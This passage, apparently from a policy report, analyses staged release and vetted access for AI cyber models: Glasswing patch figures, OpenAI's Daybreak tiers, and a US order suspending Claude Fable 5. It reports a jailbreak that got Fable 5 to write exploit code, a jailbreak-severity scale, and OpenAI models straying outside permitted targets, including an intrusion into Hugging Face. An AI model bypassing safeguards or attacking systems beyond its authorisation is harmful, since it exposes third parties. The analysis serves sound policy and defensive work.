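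Staged release applies the same idea to a capability by warning defenders before the public can use it. But a single flaw usually has a known owner and a fixed deadline, whereas a model that finds flaws affects nearly every program in the world. Anthropic alone also decided when the private period would end.

### How many flaws have defenders fixed?

When Mythos Preview launched, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found. Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard for open-source software, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

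| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled because Anthropic reported flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them. By November, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of these as real, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers.

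The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave several reasons for the slow start. Maintainers were still within their 90-day window, and some had probably issued fixes without announcing them. But Anthropic also admitted that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the early deadlines had passed, so the 90-day window can no longer explain most of the spring backlog.

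The figures probably overstate the problem in one respect. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and some of those may describe flaws that do not exist.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck checked the project's records when it was almost five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws, although the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 other entries. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws, but Garrity worked from Anthropic's own published records, and he still thinks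 AI is very useful for finding flaws.

Claude's severity ratings looked more accurate at launch, when outside contractors agreed exactly with 89 per cent of them in a sample of 198 reports. The contractors judged each flaw in isolation, whereas a maintainer also knows whether an attacker could reach that part of the code. The maintainers' ratings are therefore a better guide to the danger, and they suggest that counts based on Claude's ratings include many lesser problems.

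Companies that own their code have patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. These customers could assign paid staff to the work and did not have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found.

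*Patching in the AI age* (CNA, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys. Experts told CNA that companies were rushing to install emergency patches without full testing, and that this had probably contributed to a series of outages that month. The evidence that patches caused particular outages is mixed. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its nearly 24-hour outage to a bug in a July update, but the US transportation secretary blamed the grounding of all flights on a contractor who was replacing copper wiring.

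More flaws also do not mean proportionately more danger. The public count of new flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told CNA that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. Lichtenberg adds that the number of flaws that need urgent patching has hardly grown. A defender with limited time would therefore do better to fix the few hundred most dangerous flaws than to work through the list in order.

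### Gans's model of the head start

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026), the economist Joshua Gans studies how a head start interacts with liability, meaning the share of a breach's cost that the defender has to pay. He imagines a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker needs only one to break in.

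A policymaker chooses how long the bank may use the AI model before the attacker can, and how much liability the bank bears. Without liability, the bank might waste its head start, since other people would bear much of the harm. But under full liability, the bank may spend more on extra defence than society saves in avoided harm, because once both sides are searching for flaws, an attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly will hurry to find one first. Partial liability can therefore be the better policy.

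Suppose that stronger liability makes the bank spend another $3 million on repairs. This would prevent $5 million of expected harm if the attacker kept to the same pace, but it might prevent only $2 million if the attacker sped up in response, which is less than the repairs cost. During the head start, the attacker has no access and cannot speed up, so the bank gets the full $5 million benefit. A longer window can therefore justify stronger liability, because the bank does more of its repairs while the attacker is unable to react. In the main version of Gans's model, a long enough window makes full liability the best choice.

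A long window also makes everyone else wait for a useful product. Depending on how much they lose by waiting, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately. When the public would gain a lot from early access, the best policy may combine a shorter window with weaker liability. Gans also finds that if AI makes both sides better at searching, staging becomes the best choice in more situations, but the window need not get longer.

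These results assume that the bank initially has few exploitable flaws and that the window keeps the attacker out. The leak of Mythos Preview makes the second assumption doubtful. Gans also assumes that the bank can repair its own software, whereas a real bank relies on code from many suppliers and volunteers. Higher liability could make the bank hire more staff, but it would not help an unpaid maintainer who owes the bank nothing. For open-source code, funding maintainers would be a better incentive.

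### What defenders do with the time

How much a staged release achieves depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose that a company's software has 1,000 flaws, no new ones appear, and defenders have 12 weeks. If they fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each week, 1,000 × 0.9¹², or about 282, will be left. If they fix 1 per cent a week, 1,000 × 0.99¹², or about 886, will be left, and they would need 126 weeks to get down to 282.

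Slow repair looks even worse because an attacker needs to find only one flaw. Suppose that after release the attacker has a one in a thousand chance of finding any particular flaw. With all 1,000 flaws in place, the chance of a breach is about 63 per cent. The fast team cuts it to about 25 per cent, but the slow team only to 59 per cent. Doubling the slow team's window to 24 weeks would still leave 786 flaws and a 54 per cent chance of a breach.

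Anthropic's open-source figures are close to the slow case. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the reported flaws while an average of about 3,000 were waiting, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the backlog per week. The true rate is probably higher, because some reports were mistaken and some fixes went unnoticed. Maintainers may also have fixed the worst flaws first. Still, the rate would have to be several times higher for maintainers to fix most of the flaws in a window of a few months.

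A patch also protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers, who may study the change to find the flaw. Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into exploits. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an essay critical of Anthropic, cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 companies fully dealt with only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were already using. Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws does not measure how many users have installed the patches.

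### Is the window too short?

A company that plans for a year's lead from staged release may get only a few weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after the launch of Glasswing, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the institute's simulated network attack. On 2 June, Anthropic still expected many other companies to take 6 to 12 months to build comparable models. By July, an open-weight developer's model had completed the same attack once.

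Even so, a few weeks can help a team that is ready to use them. At two weeks per serious flaw, a well-staffed project could fix several batches before Fable 5 came out. The public release also did not fully end the head start, because ordinary customers faced filters on cyber requests that Glasswing partners did not. This protection lasts only as long as the filters work and no rival sells the same capability without them. The calculation above suggests that slow maintainers would benefit more from extra staff than from a longer window, which Anthropic could not have guaranteed anyway.

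### Who benefits from early access?

Most of Glasswing's first partners were among the world's largest technology companies. Small hospitals and software firms had no access, and they would face the same attackers once similar models spread. Lindner warned that smaller companies might be unable to keep up. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

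In its defence, the company argues that large suppliers protect their customers as well as themselves. A hospital that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, and a flaw in the Linux kernel affects most of the world's servers. Starting with widely used software therefore protects more people than giving the same access to companies picked at random. This is a good reason to choose Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker reason to choose a bank whose software nobody else uses.

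The division of the money is harder to defend. Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits for its own model as in donations to open-source groups, but the shortage turned out to be of people to check and fix the flaws. Credits can pay for a model to write patches as well as find flaws, and the company later formed a partnership to help maintainers sort through bug reports. In October it also opened its vetted-access programme to a wider range of security professionals. But if a developer's model creates work for volunteers, the developer should pay for more of that work.

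### Is "too dangerous to release" good marketing?

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Sam Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", but Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so he had his own reasons for saying so. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, has no such obvious interest. His blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the project a fantastic publicity move, rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain.

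The essay on competitive moats goes further, reporting that other models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1, produced similar findings when run inside well-designed software that planned the search, tested each idea and kept notes. A later version, GLM 5.2, built a complete exploit against a component of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware. On this view, the surrounding software matters more than the model, and restricting one model mostly protects its developer's market position.

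These results seriously challenge any claim that only Mythos can find such flaws. They are weaker evidence that the other models are equally dangerous, because a specialist designed the system around them and one successful exploit is little evidence of how often they succeed. Anthropic was mainly concerned about a model that could build exploits without an expert's guidance. AISI's network test, which Anthropic did not run, supports that concern.

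Restricting the model probably brought Anthropic valuable publicity, but it also meant giving up sales for a time. Neither fact shows whether the danger was real. The objection is stronger against the company's claims of success, because outsiders still rely heavily on its own numbers to judge them. Anthropic could partly answer it by publishing how many of the 10,000 serious flaws its partners found have been fixed, which neither its May update nor its open-source dashboard gives.

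## How do vetted-access programmes work?

In a vetted-access programme, a developer keeps selling access to a dangerous capability and loosens the safeguards only for customers it has checked. Staged release ends once the public has the model, but vetting can continue for as long as the developer thinks the capability is dangerous. The main example is OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak.

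### Checking the user as well as the request

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. A filter that checks only the wording must treat both alike, but a developer that also knows who is asking can treat them differently.

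OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and added classifiers to monitor for suspicious activity. It expected these measures to hinder some honest security work. According to a summary by daily.dev, individuals could get fewer refusals by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Security researchers who needed more could seek an invitation to use more permissive models. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's rules against stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

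On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its own vetted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose requests it does not store, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it cannot easily see what they are doing.

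### Less restricted, but not more capable

By May OpenAI had three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber did run it, and broke into the test server.

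OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of critical infrastructure defenders, with stronger verification and account controls. They could use it for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. The middle level was for most other security work, such as studying malware and checking that a patch works, and its safeguards still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

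OpenAI trained the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5. It did not describe the preview as more capable, or expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. If a vetted model is only more permissive, an attacker who jailbreaks the public model gets much the same help, so vetting protects no better than the public model's safeguards. If the vetted model is also more capable, jailbreaking the public model no longer gives an attacker the same help, but an honest defender whom OpenAI turns away loses more.

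In June, OpenAI replaced the preview with a more capable model for vetted users, which *Daybreak* (2026) called the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that it scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. The gain was small. The next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better than the general model GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test that also graded written reports.

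### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August OpenAI divided trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from frontier models, and each tier addresses a different cause. Daybreak Blue loosens the screening system around general models, which can block a request before the model answers. Models are also trained to decline some requests that the screening lets through, so Daybreak Red adds specialised models that OpenAI has trained to decline less.

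OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

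Loosening the screening made almost no difference here, because the model's training was enough to stop nearly all of these requests. Blue can still be useful, since OpenAI chose requests that go beyond what Blue is for, but the result shows that most of the added danger comes with Red.

In one of the examples OpenAI published, a user asked for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief would want it too. The model's refusals offer little protection for requests like this, so safety depends on OpenAI choosing the right customer and noticing if it chose wrongly.

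### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, a general model whose hacking abilities had led the company to delay its release. Customers could use Astra with standard safeguards, but they needed Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals on security work. In November, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI was extending early tests of Astra for defensive work to more Blue users. By 30 November, OpenAI gave Blue users fewer refusals on Astra only if they worked in an organisation with Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they needed Red itself. An independent researcher with Blue therefore had to switch to a model such as GPT-6 Sol or accept Astra's ordinary refusals.

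GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. It is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research and rated Critical, the higher of the two thresholds in its framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI released it to select Red customers and planned to give the rest access over the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer.

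GPT-6 Cyber is clearly more than a permissive copy of Astra. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that in a test of web penetration testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent of what there was to find, against 32 per cent for Astra. In another test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all.

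OpenAI's researchers also used the model to find 81 serious new flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. Johnson reported that the owners had patched all the flaws, but CNA reported only that Mozilla had begun to release fixes, and ETV Bharat reported that some of the Linux fixes were still in progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* noted that there had been little independent checking of the results.

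According to International Business Times, OpenAI also built safeguards into the model itself, including monitoring for cyber tasks, checks on whether the model stays within the user's permissions, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. By default, programs can send requests to the model only from networks OpenAI has approved. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request is risky.

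### Who can use what, and how they apply

At the end of November 2026, access looked like this:

| Level | Who can get it | What OpenAI checks | What the models help with | What stays off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer with access to the model | Nothing specific to security work | Code review, patching, planning defences | Most exploit writing, and all cyber-specialised models |
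| Daybreak Blue | Adults on a paid plan in supported regions, organisations, governments | Identity and a hardware key for individuals; purpose and security work for organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | Most advanced attack techniques, and the specialised models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other enterprises | A separate, stricter review | Penetration testing and exploit development, including with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Systems the customer has no permission to test |
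| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with separate approval for this model | The customer's security setup and network addresses | The most advanced exploit research | Also, some requests that could severely harm essential services |

According to OpenAI, an individual who wants Daybreak Blue must first secure their account. They register two ways of signing in, at least one of which must be a physical security key that plugs into or taps against a device. They can then no longer sign in by password or text message. Next, they verify their identity and choose the key they will use for Daybreak. OpenAI then decides whether to approve them, and completing every step does not guarantee approval.

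Organisations apply by describing their security work, the tasks they want help with and the accounts they will use. After approval, an administrator chooses which staff or projects get access, and users have to switch it on. Customers in either tier cannot resell access or build it into a product for their own clients. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI said in August that both tiers were open to approved individuals.

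Monitoring is the most contentious part of the arrangement. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Johnson reported that this angered security researchers, who feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that researchers could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

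Matin's distinction is reasonable, but it does not remove the difficulty. A security researcher's session may contain details of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Keeping a record of the session gives OpenAI a better chance of spotting an attacker, but it also means storing information that attackers would like to steal.

### How Anthropic and Google divide access

Anthropic sells two versions of a model. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has filters on cyber requests, but only vetted users can use Claude Mythos, which lacks those filters.

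Anthropic's arrangement is simpler than OpenAI's, but it offers fewer options between public and fully trusted access. A hobbyist who wants to study malware might qualify for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue without getting access to the most dangerous models. If the only alternative to Fable is Mythos, Anthropic must either give the hobbyist Mythos or leave them with Fable's filters. When those filters block a request, however, the customer still gets an answer from an older model. OpenAI's screening can also pass a request to a weaker model, but users may get only a warning or an error.

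Google also restricted access to its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced it in September. Shao reports that Google has since begun giving vetted defenders a version of Argon without cyber safeguards, through a programme called Fairwind. All three companies now offer a less restricted model to security professionals they have chosen.

### What a good screening test still misses

Suppose that a hypothetical programme has 100,000 applicants, 100 of whom are malicious. Its checks stop 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the rest. The programme therefore admits 10 malicious applicants and refuses 4,995 legitimate ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the 5,085 people it refuses are malicious, so a refusal is very poor evidence that someone is malicious. Any screening for something rare has the same problem.

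The first round of checks turns away about 55 legitimate users for each attacker it stops. A second check might stop half of the remaining attackers and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the remaining legitimate users. It would then keep out five more attackers and about 4,745 more legitimate users, or about 949 for each attacker. Stricter screening quickly raises the number of legitimate users refused per attacker stopped, because so few attackers are left to find.

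Whether stricter checks are worth their drawbacks depends on what the ten attackers could do with the model. If it would only give them a little more help with reading code, the checks probably aren't worth it. But if it can write exploits for hundreds of flaws in the software that runs most servers, ten attackers may be far too many, since one of them could attack thousands of systems or sell the exploits to others. OpenAI's decision to make the checks stricter for more dangerous models therefore makes sense.

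The example also assumes that each attacker applies only once. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance each time would probably get in within seven tries if they could reapply under a new name. Requiring identity documents and physical keys makes this harder. Monitoring can also reduce the number of attackers without the developer having to refuse more applicants. If it caught eight of the ten attackers before they did any harm, only two would be left, although the developer might suspend some innocent users by mistake.

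A more basic weakness of identity checks is that they establish who someone is but little about what they intend. Max Justicz, who runs the technical side of a robotics company and studies security as a hobby, told Fernholz (*OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*) that he got into Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. A criminal with a clean record could do the same. But knowing a user's name makes it easier to ban or prosecute them afterwards, which may deter people within reach of the police.

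Justicz's case is also good evidence for admitting people like him, whom a programme restricted to large companies would have excluded. He had GPT-5.6 Sol examine some code in which he had once found a flaw, and within two hours it found another that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The maintainers patched it. He said OpenAI seemed to have made Blue worse at finding flaws since then.

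### Small hospitals and foreign defenders

A small hospital or water company can apply for Blue, but it may have nobody who could use it. Red is even harder for them to use, because it is for penetration testers and exploit researchers, and few small organisations employ any. Giving every hospital GPT-6 Cyber would therefore do little for most of them and would give attackers many more accounts to steal.

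OpenAI tries to reach these organisations through security companies. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the partners. A partner uses the model on a customer's systems within limits they have both agreed. The customer gets the findings and help with repairs, but never the model itself. This is probably the best arrangement for an organisation with no security staff, which also needs somebody to judge the findings and install the fixes.

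An organisation that is granted access still has to pay for the service. Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money to find several exploits, and a consultancy would also charge for its staff. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources. Nonprofits and open-source maintainers can also ask for help, but *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that OpenAI guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

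Defenders in some countries cannot get access even if they can pay, because OpenAI cannot approve applicants in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. A company may have good reasons to leave out a country, such as being unable to verify identity documents there. But hospitals in that country run the same software as hospitals elsewhere, and attackers can reach them from anywhere. Partners with international offices may be able to help some of them.

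### Stolen accounts and straying models

The physical keys protect approved accounts, which are worth stealing because the thief skips the vetting. A user can be tricked into typing a password on a fake website, but these keys work only with the real site, and the secret inside each one cannot be copied. Someone who loses all their keys must use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice if a thief has started the process.

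The keys do not protect against a dishonest employee, or against an intruder who has taken over a computer where the user is already signed in. The people who got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced had help from inside a contractor, and vetting the partner companies did not prevent that. OpenAI's network restriction on GPT-6 Cyber adds some protection, since a stolen software credential is useless outside the approved network, but an attacker already inside the network could still use the credential.

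Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from going beyond its instructions. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, customers worried that a model testing their company might attack someone else's, so OpenAI included an imitation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, the model went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Real networks are more varied than these tests, but if the improvement roughly holds, it may prevent more harm than another identity check on the same customers.

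### Should a company decide who may defend themselves?

OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It says it aims to make advanced tools as widely available as it can while preventing misuse. It wants to decide who gets access using clear, objective criteria, such as the identity checks that banks run on their customers, and to automate these decisions over time.

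Daybreak Blue comes fairly close to this aim for individuals. The requirements are public, and most people with a paid account, a document and a suitable key can at least complete the steps. But OpenAI also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of opinion and seems likely to favour established firms. Red depends even more on judgement, which is hard to avoid because no document proves that a company will use an exploit responsibly.

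The lack of an appeal is harder to justify. If verification fails and the system offers no further attempt, OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks. Some secrecy is sensible, since an attacker could use an explanation to prepare a better application, but a second person could review a refusal without revealing how the checks work. Such reviews are needed because the process can go wrong. OpenAI has admitted to a fault in it, after which the company removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, without promising to restore it.

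OpenAI also has a commercial interest in who gets access. Shao describes security as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses, and some of the biggest security companies are its partners. A small firm that competes with one of them needs OpenAI's approval to use the same tools. If OpenAI rejects the firm, there is no independent body it can appeal to, though this does not show that OpenAI has treated anyone unfairly.

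These problems are a good reason to give public authorities a role. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected representatives and regulators should set the acceptable risk, and this applies here too, since the public is also harmed when a hospital cannot defend itself. A public body could set minimum criteria, hear appeals and require developers to publish how many applicants they refuse and how many approved accounts they later ban. It could also pay for hospitals and water companies to get help, since governments already know which services people depend on.

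Governments have conflicts of interest too. Their intelligence agencies use software flaws to spy, so they might prefer that some flaws stay open or that some foreign defenders stay weak. Governments would probably also be slower than a company that has released four cyber models in a year. If they only set rules and heard appeals, they would avoid the worst of these problems, because officials would not need to approve each customer. Developers would still run the checks and watch for misuse, since they have the records and staff.

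## What can governments do about a model already on sale?

In a vetted-access programme, the developer chooses who gets a dangerous capability, but a government can overrule that choice. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models it had released three days earlier, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, but the order had applied existing export law in a new and questionable way.

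### An executive order on voluntary vetting

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to show the government their most capable models before release. His officials had argued about this for months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the vetting compulsory, and in May Trump rejected a draft that gave the government 90 days with each model. The final order allows up to 30 days.

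Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes an order that gave three departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A participating developer submits a model, and officials run classified tests of its hacking ability. If the model passes a classified threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. Officials can also help choose those partners, but the order contains no criteria for doing so.

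National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* points out that the order forbids anyone to read it as authority for compulsory licensing. This assurance covers only what officials can do under the order itself. The Commerce Department has separate powers over exports under an act of Congress, and it used them ten days later.

TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* warns that companies with government contracts may have to participate in even the voluntary part as an unofficial condition of doing business.

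### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released the filtered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The framework did not exist yet, but the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks, along with AISI and private testers. By Anthropic's count, the testing took thousands of hours in total.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the Commerce Department sent the company a letter on a Friday afternoon barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

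The government had restricted foreigners' access, but Americans lost the models too. Customers had never needed to prove their nationality to use Fable 5, so Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to verify users' nationality. Such checks would make the next order less disruptive, but they would require companies to collect identity documents from many ordinary users. They might also tempt a government to issue such orders more often, since fewer of its own citizens would complain.

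### What alarmed the government

The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the fullest account comes from Anthropic, which received it. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and acted on it.

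Officials had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so the safeguards are all that separate the public version from one that Anthropic would give only to selected defenders. A jailbreak that worked on every kind of cyber request would have given much of Mythos 5's ability to anyone with a subscription. When a new jailbreak is reported, nobody can be sure how many kinds of request it works on.

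Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique was a minor jailbreak and that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. It sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests and also many that are probably harmless, which leaves what it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

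To support this, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the marginal risk of the bypass was close to zero for the flaws in the report, since an attacker could have used a weaker model without a jailbreak.

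This evidence is good but incomplete. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back. The tests covered only a few easy flaws, so they cannot show that the same technique would have failed on harder ones, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. The company says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It also says CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so a published report from its testers would be more convincing than a sentence in Anthropic's announcement.

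Anthropic's second objection does not depend on those tests. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because people can find narrow jailbreaks for every safeguard in the industry. AISI's testing supports that last claim, since its staff found a way past every system they examined. A workable standard therefore has to depend on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

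### How the order ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress". Fable 5 remained unavailable.

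The less restricted model, Mythos 5, came back before the one with filters. Anthropic already knew who used Mythos 5, so the government could approve a list of customers, which it could not do for a product that anyone could buy. Vetted access allowed the government to relax the order in stages.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

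By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, to warn them quickly of serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a common standard for the industry.

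With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score each one on four points:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A universal jailbreak that works on the first try and circulates online would score high on all four. A shared scale like this could have given Commerce a reason to act or wait that others could check. But the companies drafting it also sell the models, so a government would want its own testers to score serious cases.

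Anthropic's promises resemble what the executive order had invited developers to offer. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and might have made the same promises anyway. But it made them while its newest product was off the market, and other developers could see what refusing to cooperate might lead to.

### How an "is-informed" letter works

Exporters usually learn from published rules whether they need a licence. The Commerce Department can also write to one company and tell it that it needs a licence for a particular transaction or customer. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It keeps the letters private, and public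 rules often follow.

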